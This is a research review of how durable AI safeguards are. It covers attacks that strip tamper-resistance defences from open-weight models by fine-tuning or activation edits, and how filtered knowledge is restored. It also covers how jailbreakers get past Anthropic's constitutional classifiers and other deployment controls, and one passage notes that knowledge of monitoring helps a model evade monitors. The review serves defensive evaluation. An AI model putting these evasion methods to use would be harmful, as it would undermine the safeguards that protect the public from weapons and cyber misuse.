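The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, for example by scrambling the model's representations of dangerous biology. The developer then trains the model further against simulated attacks, aiming to make that safeguard survive fine-tuning.

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. TAR adds two losses together:

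total loss = a × K(θ) + b × average of R(attack(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and K is the loss for keeping the model's abilities. K rises if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or if its representations of that text drift from what they were before the second stage.

The expression attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, each a small adjustment to them. R measures how badly the safeguard has failed in that tampered model, and TAR averages it over several attacks. For dangerous knowledge, R is low if the tampered model assigns about equal probability to every possible next word in a dangerous text. For refusals, R is low if the tampered model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

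The numbers a and b set the balance between the two aims. For biology, a was 1 and b was 4, so a change that lowered R by 1 would count as an improvement even if it raised K by almost 4. A developer who worried less about tampering could lower b and keep more of the model's abilities.

The choice of R made a large difference. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When TAR's designers did the same, the simulated attack went badly for a few steps and then recovered. With their own version of R, the attack eventually failed at all 64 steps.

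The researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert subjects close to weapons development. Guessing scores 25 per cent. The original model got 70.5 per cent of the biosecurity questions right. With TAR it got 28.1 per cent, and after 26 fine-tuning attacks it averaged 35.2 per cent. Models with other safeguards went back up to between 61 and 66 per cent. TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

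TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers worked 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

The claims for TAR shrank between versions of the paper. In September 2024, the abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* said that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The version published at a conference in 2025 says "hundreds of steps". The earlier version reported 28 attacks, usually of 1,000 steps and sometimes of 5,000, while the later one reported 26, usually of 500. The later version also thanks Qi and four of his co-authors for discussions.

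### Why the defences looked stronger than they were

Qi and colleagues, including Peter Henderson, who had helped propose self-destructing models, tested the published RepNoise and TAR models in 2024. They used only fine-tuning, the kind of attack both defences were supposed to stop, and both failed.

One fault in the original tests was too little repetition. Fine-tuning results depend partly on chance, such as the order of the training examples, which RepNoise's designers had kept fixed. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of their settings, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended one. They also repeated three attacks that TAR had reportedly survived, at least partly. Each attack got the model above 60 per cent on the biosecurity test in at least one of five runs.

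In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's-level test of TAR at MIT, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack could succeed on one run and fail on another. TAR did make the model harder to tamper with, but an attacker whose run fails loses only some computing time and can try again. If an attack works one time in five, someone who runs it ten times has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. When the Great Firewall blocked connections at random, repetition instead helped the censor, because each new connection was another chance to catch the user.

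The original tests also covered too few variations. Qi and colleagues' attacks succeeded more reliably when they used a popular training program instead of the designers' own code. With a modest change to the training schedule, an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed succeeded consistently.

Even the format of the questions affected the score. The first published TAR model scored about 25 per cent on the biosecurity test when given the bare questions. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored more than 45 per cent. TAR's designers had meanwhile found a mistake in their training data and released a corrected model, which didn't have this weakness.

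Averages hid the most successful attacks, which are the ones an attacker would use. Of the 28 attacks in the earlier TAR paper, 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same biology data. Only two used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and changes a small add-on instead of the whole model, and both worked. The later paper's average of 35.2 per cent has the same problem. Six of its 26 attacks brought the model above 50 per cent, and the best reached 68 per cent, close to the undefended model's 70.5 per cent.

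Finally, the designers' tests missed much of the damage that TAR did to the model. Qi and colleagues compared the corrected TAR model with the original on a wider range of tasks.

| Test | Without TAR | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Writing computer code (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

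TAR's designers had measured how much knowledge the model lost mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When the model had to write a longer answer, it often produced nonsense, even for harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It had also become more willing to answer harmful requests outside biology.

Both defences were presented as removing harmful information, but Qi and colleagues doubt that they did. Fine-tuning RepNoise on 100 harmless examples brought back much of its ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning TAR on the material it was meant to retain brought back much of its knowledge of dangerous biology. Neither set of data should have taught the models anything dangerous, so the information was probably still there. TAR seems to have worked partly by making the start of fine-tuning unstable, which wrecked the model before it could relearn anything, and attackers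 who avoided this instability got past the defence.

This pattern is common enough that Casper and colleagues discount designers' own figures. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test the defences, the best result Casper and colleagues know of is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that survive repeated fine-tuning also tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

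### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against the same set of attacks. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a defence added by other researchers, such as TAR, representation rerouting or latent adversarial training.

The team used nine kinds of tampering. Two were accidental and used harmless data, which could still weaken the safeguards. Six used harmful data, and the ninth changed the model's internal activity without changing its weights. For each model and kind of tampering, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that did the most harm. An automatic judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

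The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its previous score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, the search could pick a model that complied with every request but was no longer very useful. When the search selected only for harmfulness, the MMLU-Pro score of one version of Qwen fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

At least one attack worked well on each of the 21 models. The worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for every model and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table compares the original Llama model with two of its defended versions. CRL is a method related to representation rerouting.

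| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Worst-case harmfulness | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| With CRL | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| With TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the model's exam score had already fallen by 27 points, more than half, before anyone tampered with it. About 8 of those points were lost to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. The model would be a poor assistant for legitimate users as well as for attackers who stripped its safeguards.

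Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, using the designers' recommended settings. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but attackers could still make those models harmful. Four others changed the average result of malicious tampering by at most 0.04 on two of the three models. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

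Some of these defences were designed for weaker attacks, so the team also tried a weaker one, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. They tuned two defences against it. Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3 8B Instruct. Against the full attack, every tuned defence still ended with a score of at least 0.82.

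The weakened attack reasonably represents some accidents. A company might fine-tune a model on its customers' messages without noticing that a few are abusive. But someone who wants to remove a safeguard has no reason to limit the harmful data to 2 per cent.

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those that worry governments. Hossain and colleagues tried a few attacks on larger models and found no sign that size made them more resistant. After similar tampering, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 for harmfulness and the 8-billion version scored 0.83. These scores are also limited because an answer can be specific and convincing but still wrong.

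### Safety and ability during an attack

A test that looks only at the end of an attack can miss how long a defence held. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) therefore checked 11 models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks. The score at each check was the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model got wrong, multiplied by its average score on three general tests. A model that got 60 per cent of the biosecurity questions wrong and 60 per cent of the general ones right would score 0.36. The paper then combined these scores into a single score for the whole attack.

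TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its model got about 92 per cent of the dangerous questions wrong, which is worse than guessing, and averaged about 14 per cent on the general tests. TAR's designers had noted that overwriting a model with random noise would make it strongly tamper-resistant but useless.

Latent adversarial training scored 0.321, the best of the three defences in the comparison. But an undefended Llama model scored 0.316, and with only 100 questions in each test, the difference may be due to chance. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, had the highest score, 0.358.

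### Tampering without fine-tuning

Most defences are trained against simulated fine-tuning attacks, so they may not stop other kinds of tampering. Kuo and colleagues removed refusals from models protected by SEAM and TAR without any fine-tuning, as they had done with an undefended model. With SEAM, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 2 per cent or less to between 73 and 96 per cent, depending on the set of requests. TAR held up better, and on one set the share rose from 5 to 26 per cent. As before, a request counts as answered if any of 96 altered versions of the model answered it. When Kuo and colleagues added this kind of tampering to the attacks simulated in training, its success fell by only 10 to 20 per cent.

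*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in three other models, including a small Llama with a self-destructing safeguard. Changes to the model's instructions or internal activity, which require far fewer resources than fine-tuning, greatly increased the share of harmful answers. A developer who tested only against fine-tuning would have missed these attacks.

### A theoretical limit

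In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that a large class of defences has a deeper problem than the lack of the right training method, which better research might supply. Rosati had previously helped to invent RepNoise.

Many defences try to slow down learning. Fine-tuning is like walking downhill in fog, where the height of the ground is the loss. The walker can take long steps where the ground curves gently, but where it curves sharply, a long step may overshoot and end up higher than before. The largest safe step is roughly 1 divided by the curvature. Even for the best possible method that uses only the slope, the number of steps guaranteed to be enough grows with the square root of the curvature, so a defender who makes the curvature 10,000 times greater makes that number about 100 times greater.

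Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef on this principle. It greatly enlarges some of the numbers that govern curvature and adds layers that cancel nearly all of the effect on the model's answers. The model's scores on ordinary tests changed by no more than about one point. In one experiment, the team enlarged the chosen numbers by a factor of 10,000 and then tried to restore the model's knowledge of dangerous biology with a standard training method. They tried different learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and the model broke down within about 15 steps at all of them.

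SpecDef thus avoids TAR's damage to ordinary abilities, but it also slows harmless fine-tuning. A hospital adapting the model to its own records would have the same trouble as an attacker, and the freedom to adapt a model is one of the main reasons for publishing its weights.

It also fails against an attacker who understands it. Rosati and colleagues proved that an attacker can undo this kind of defence by making the model larger. A model about *k* times the size can reduce the enlarged numbers to their *k*th root. If the largest is 10,000, a model four times the original size can reduce it to 10. If the defender then makes that number 10,000 times larger, raising it to 100 million, the attacker needs a model only twice as large as before, or eight times the original size, to reduce it to 10 again.

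Under the proof's assumptions, defences can slow learning without limit only by changing the weights in this way, so attackers can undo all of them with similar effort. The assumptions are fairly general, but the proof doesn't cover defences that do something other than slow learning. Rosati and colleagues conclude that researchers need to look for one. They still recommend methods like SpecDef against accidents and careless users, who would not know how to undo them.

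### What a higher price would have to achieve

Designers of these defences, like Henderson and colleagues, mainly hope to raise the attacker's costs, and few promise that the defences can never be removed. The TAR paper adds a legal reason to build them. American law expects companies to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and a developer who made no effort to protect a model might be liable for its misuse.

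Despite their criticism, Qi and colleagues accept that a limited defence can be useful if its makers state the limits. They compare it to a safe with a TL-15 rating, which means that an expert with common burglary tools needs at least 15 minutes to break in. The buyer can add an alarm and count on a guard arriving within that time. No guard arrives when someone tampers with weights on a private computer, so even a week's delay gains the developer little unless it makes the attacker give up.

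Current defences make tampering more expensive, but it costs very little to begin with. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, a model protected by TAR relearned dangerous biology in 66 to 126 steps at four of the five learning rates, while an undefended Llama model needed 10 to 30. TAR prevented relearning for all 510 steps only at the lowest learning rate. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps cost tens of dollars, which implies that 100 steps cost around a dollar. At that price, a defence that makes tampering several times more expensive adds less than a dollar to the cost.

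Making a safeguard more expensive to remove does less good when one person can remove it and share the result. Suppose a new defence raised the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 a hundredfold, from about $1,200 to $120,000. Most hobbyists would stop, which matters because they make many of the stripped variants on Hugging Face. But a company or a criminal group could still pay, and then share the stripped model. The cost has to be high enough to deter everyone who is able to remove the safeguard and willing to share the model.

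The defenders' argument would be much stronger if an outside team spent a large, stated budget tampering with a protected model and still failed to produce a capable harmful one. The team would have to be free to use any kind of tampering and to try repeatedly, and its budget would have to include skilled labour and data collection as well as computing. The protected model would also have to be good enough that people chose it over an unprotected rival. None of the defences in TamperBench came close to this.

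Hadley knew of no major open release that followed a test of this kind, but Casper and colleagues name one. OpenAI tried harmful fine-tuning on gpt-oss before release and published the results. After release, anyone could measure how long it took for a copy to appear that lacked the safeguards but worked as well as the original. For GLM-5.3, which had no special defence, copies without the safeguards were on Hugging Face within about two months. By comparison, the Xbox One's lowest-level protection lasted more than 12 years.

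## Does leaving dangerous material out of training last longer?

The defences in TamperBench were meant to protect models that had already learned the dangerous material, whereas data filtering keeps that material out of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, presents filtering as a response to the weakness of refusal training.

Teaching a model a subject that was filtered out of its training data is harder than removing its refusals. Someone has to find text that explains the subject and train the model on it until the model learns it. A person who wants the model's help because they know no virology may not know which papers to collect. A virologist would know and needs the help less, but could share the retrained model with people who do need it.

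### Deleting knowledge afterwards

With unlearning, a developer tries to get the same result in a finished model by training it further to damage its knowledge of one subject while preserving the rest. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representations of the unwanted subject towards a random direction.

Unlearning has a poor record. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites a series of studies in which a few steps of fine-tuning defeated it. As with RepNoise and TAR, even harmless text can undo it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models protected by circuit breaking, a form of representation rerouting, on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, and the protection quickly wore off. Models trained on filtered data got no better at the dangerous subject when fine-tuned on the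 same articles, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

### How the "Deep Ignorance" filter worked

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They wanted the models to know as little as possible about subjects closely related to biological weapons.

The researchers began with 24,453 documents on those subjects and had an AI model list the key terms. A simple program then searched all the training text for these terms. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained too few to be flagged and went straight into the training set. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version added a check in the last stage of training, where a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. This cut the share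 discarded at that stage from about 9 to 5 per cent. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The researchers tested the models with WMDP's biosecurity questions, but first they had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent. They removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model could not compare the choices. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

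O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of documents they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models with circuit breaking.

Supplying the information in the prompt was much more effective. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this. But none of the defences held when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also gave them the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, so this weakness may matter less than one would think from the scores.

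They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data to make the truth harder to learn later. This didn't convincingly improve on filtering, and the models' scores on the dangerous questions often went up. The researchers suspect that even false biology texts helped the models guess the right answers.

Ten thousand training steps still cost an attacker little. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its documents and questions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had a suitable dataset could undo the filtering with less than $100 of computing.

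### Later tests

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, which let them keep more of the surrounding harmless text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30.

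An attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one as to restore a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU. After refusal training, the filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more harmless ones. But a model trained with whole documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

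When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the filter's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more harmless knowledge.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained models against the unwanted subject during pre-training. They removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives the number of tokens from medical papers that an attacker needed to restore the model's ability to predict such papers.

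| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | Filtering plus suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest models, recovery took about 20 times as many resources after suppression during training as after filtering alone. Unlearning, applied after training with the same amount of medical text, added little. The suppressed models got slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep, but their general ability hardly changed.

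The figures for filtering alone are surprisingly low. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million. The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicted the next word of a medical paper, and a model may pick up the style and vocabulary of such papers well before it can answer expert questions. Even so, their result is a reason not to assume that filtered models in general can withstand 10,000 steps.

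Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering in a case where an attacker can easily get the excluded data. They studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and which scientists use to predict the effects of mutations. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left them about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all the lost ability and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model. Most of these sequences are public, so an attacker would pay for little besides computing.

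Nobody knows how these costs would change for the largest models. In Maiwald and colleagues' tests, bigger models cost more to restore, but Rathi and Radford found that bigger models needed less fine-tuning relative to the computing power spent on their original training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run costs about $50 for one of the "Deep Ignorance" models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, so a run would cost about $20,000 if the cost rises in proportion to size. The cost could be lower because K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token.

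Very large models may also learn more from whatever the filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them. They warn that a sufficiently capable model might similarly learn a dangerous skill from a few examples.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Many companies already filter their training data. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had disclosed, none had explained exactly what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Moonshot disclosed more in October 2026, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and compared the model with a version trained on the material the company had cut.

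According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed its model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

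Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each flaw, the model got the program's source code, a short hint, and three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
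|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it prevented only about a sixth of the 57.2-point rise in score from the further training. Most of the improvement evidently came from training that Moonshot kept, such as general coding. An attacker who wanted the missing ability could also download DeepSeek's model.

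These scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, although it had never gained full control of the target in the British and American institutes' tests. TechInformed reports that the institutes' tests used flaws in a browser engine.

K3.1 Pro is also a poor test of the "Deep Ignorance" approach. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts came after K3's pre-training, when the weights already contained whatever K3 had learned about security.

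Moonshot's aim was more modest than keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. Maier reports that the company did not want an open model to advance what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that it placed K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that defenders need capable open models to check old code. Its purpose was to delay the spread of the most advanced abilities, and by that standard a score of 81 per cent can be acceptable.

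The comparison measures the effect of the cuts before release, not how long that effect lasts. The weights came out in early November 2026, and a month later nobody appeared to have published an attempt to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning. Such a test would be useful, though the gap to close is only 9.5 points. The ability may be easier to restore than knowledge of biology, because the model can practise writing exploits and a computer can check whether they work, whereas finding out whether a change to a virus makes it more contagious takes a laboratory.

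### Facts, skills and behaviour

Filtering training data seems best suited to narrow facts that appear in few documents and that a model cannot work out from the rest of its training. Details of particular viruses may qualify. Hacking is a much worse fit, because many hacking skills also help programmers find and fix mistakes. Removing everything useful to an attacker would leave a model that few programmers wanted.

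Filtering also has a weaker record when developers want to change how a model behaves. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of one of these models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to tamper with. They suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or go along with a harmful request, so removing examples doesn't prevent either. Some exposure to harmful text may also help a model recognise what it should refuse.

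This is a problem for alignment pretraining, in which developers choose pre-training material to influence a model's later behaviour. Rathi and Radford suggest, for example, using fewer stories in which AI systems turn against people, or removing descriptions of how developers test and monitor their models. They expect their results to carry over to this kind of filtering, but they did not test it. A model without information about monitoring might be less able to evade monitors, because evasion depends partly on knowledge. There is less reason to expect good character acquired in pre-training to survive deliberate fine-tuning. Anyone can write examples of bad behaviour, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that makes a missing scientific subject hard to restore.

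Some researchers want to keep dangerous knowledge available to trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) belongs to a line of work in which developers train a model to store such knowledge in a separate part of its weights. They can remove that part before publishing the model and give the complete version only to people they have checked. As with data filtering, an attacker who had the missing data could still try to train the public version on it.

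### Restricting the data

If an attacker's main obstacle is finding the right data, restricting access to that data would make filtering last longer. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for classifying pathogen data by how much it could help an AI system learn to design dangerous pathogens.

| Level | What it would cover |
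|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data, with no restrictions |
| BDL-1 | Gene sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, survive outside them or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | Data on what makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist vaccines and drugs |
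| BDL-4 | Data on altered viruses that are more contagious, more harmful or better at evading immunity than natural ones |

The controls would get stricter at each level. Data providers could record who used a dataset, watch for unusual downloads and plant fake records to detect intruders. For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their programs to a secure computer and receive only results that someone had checked. They could train a model there, but if the data was especially hazardous, they could not take the model's weights away. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the levels to newly created data and lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when scientists need to share it quickly.

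Maiwald and colleagues' results give this proposal some support. When they left only some virus families out of training, a 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families and could infer little about them from the remaining viruses. In earlier work that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, fine-tuning a genetic model called Evo 2 on human viruses missing from its training data improved its predictions of which coronavirus variants would escape immunity.

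However, some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from gene sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn the most dangerous skills from less sensitive data. Many viral sequences are public and will stay public, so the restrictions would work best for laboratory measurements that nobody has made yet.

Governments probably could not do the same for hacking, because security researchers publish software flaws so that others can fix them, and most of the relevant skill comes from ordinary code.

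Restricting access to biological data has an advantage that no safeguard in open weights has, because the institution that holds the data can still tighten its rules or refuse a suspicious applicant years after a developer has published the model. But a single leaked copy of the dataset could spread as easily as a model whose safeguards have been removed.

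## How durable are controls at the deployment layer?

A company that hosts a model can change the model's safeguards for as long as it offers the service. It can also see how people try to defeat them, because every question and answer passes through its computers. Even so, UK AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But experts now need hours or days to get past those of the best-defended models, and the company can then fix the weakness for all its users at once.

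### The controls around Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added several controls beyond the model's refusal training. Classifiers checked each conversation as it happened and could block a question or cut off an answer. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to study attacks and shut down any that succeeded. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic concedes that this policy has real drawbacks for its relationship with customers.

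Anthropic wants its cybersecurity classifiers to stop ransomware and other plainly criminal work, but they also block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission. The company can't yet reliably tell which users have that permission. The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers is therefore more likely to get help with one of these tasks than with a dangerous one.

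A company can be less strict with users it knows. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first open only to a small group of testers. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

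Monitoring across conversations can take days to have an effect. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) describes using an OpenAI model on 6 August to take and grade a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Agarwal did more work of this kind, and on 8 August OpenAI revoked the access key for prohibited biological use. Agarwal found no sign that OpenAI had blocked any answers on those grounds before the ban. The ban stopped a legitimate auditor and would have come too late to keep those answers from a malicious user.

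### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's filters are the most thoroughly documented of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced classifiers designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company wrote a list of rules, or "constitution", that allowed help with chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. It then generated artificial conversations from the rules and trained the classifiers on them.

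These classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic. They also made the model 23.7 per cent more expensive to run and raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. When Anthropic offered rewards for defeating the system, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most or all forbidden questions in a field.

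Later testers found a more general weakness in having one classifier read only the question and another only the answer. An attacker could scatter a question through harmless-looking text or get the model to disguise its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the question classifier with one that reads the answer together with the question. The new arrangement was harder to fool but used 50 per cent more compute than the old pair.

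To use less computing power, the researchers split the work into two stages, much as the Great Firewall's operators did to find Tor bridges. A small classifier screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a better classifier. The small one can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

The final version screens with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity that the protected model already produces as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one open model, a probe would need about 1/20,000 as much computation as a small separate classifier. The probe averages its score over recent words, so one odd word doesn't stop an answer. The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the system combines their scores when deciding whether to block a suspicious conversation.

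In December 2025 the researchers ran this version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every million exchanges, the probe would have sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would have refused about 500.

The team paid people to attack each version using eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bypass counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of them.

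| System | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Running cost (old system = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly needs much less computing power, but there is only weak evidence that it is harder to defeat than the earlier two-stage version. At the earlier version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only one or two serious bypasses. The researchers also changed the test questions and rewards between rounds, and the systems protected different models. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the older design as rebuilt for these tests. Anthropic's reported fall of 87 per cent compares the new system with the original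 2025 figure.

Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of trying. Experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage version without a probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A bypass can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the older attack methods on Claude Opus 4 using a difficult science exam on which guessing would score 25 per cent. The model's score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one method and 32 per cent with the other. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that removing refusals from open weights reduced performance much less, though they used an easier exam. However, UK AISI's universal jailbreaks got answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so a skilled attacker may be able to avoid the loss.

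### Expert hours and automated attacks

UK AISI measured how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. They jailbroke the older model in 10 minutes using a publicly known method. The newer one took over seven hours and required a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. It credits the improvement to better safety training, live monitoring and faster repairs.

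Companies protect some subjects much better than others. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) cites the institute's finding that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to get past than closed ones. More capable models were not much safer, and in one large competition capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

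Cybersecurity has since become a main concern. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. The test lasted about six hours, according to Digital Today. Forkast reports that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that worked during long tasks such as developing exploits.

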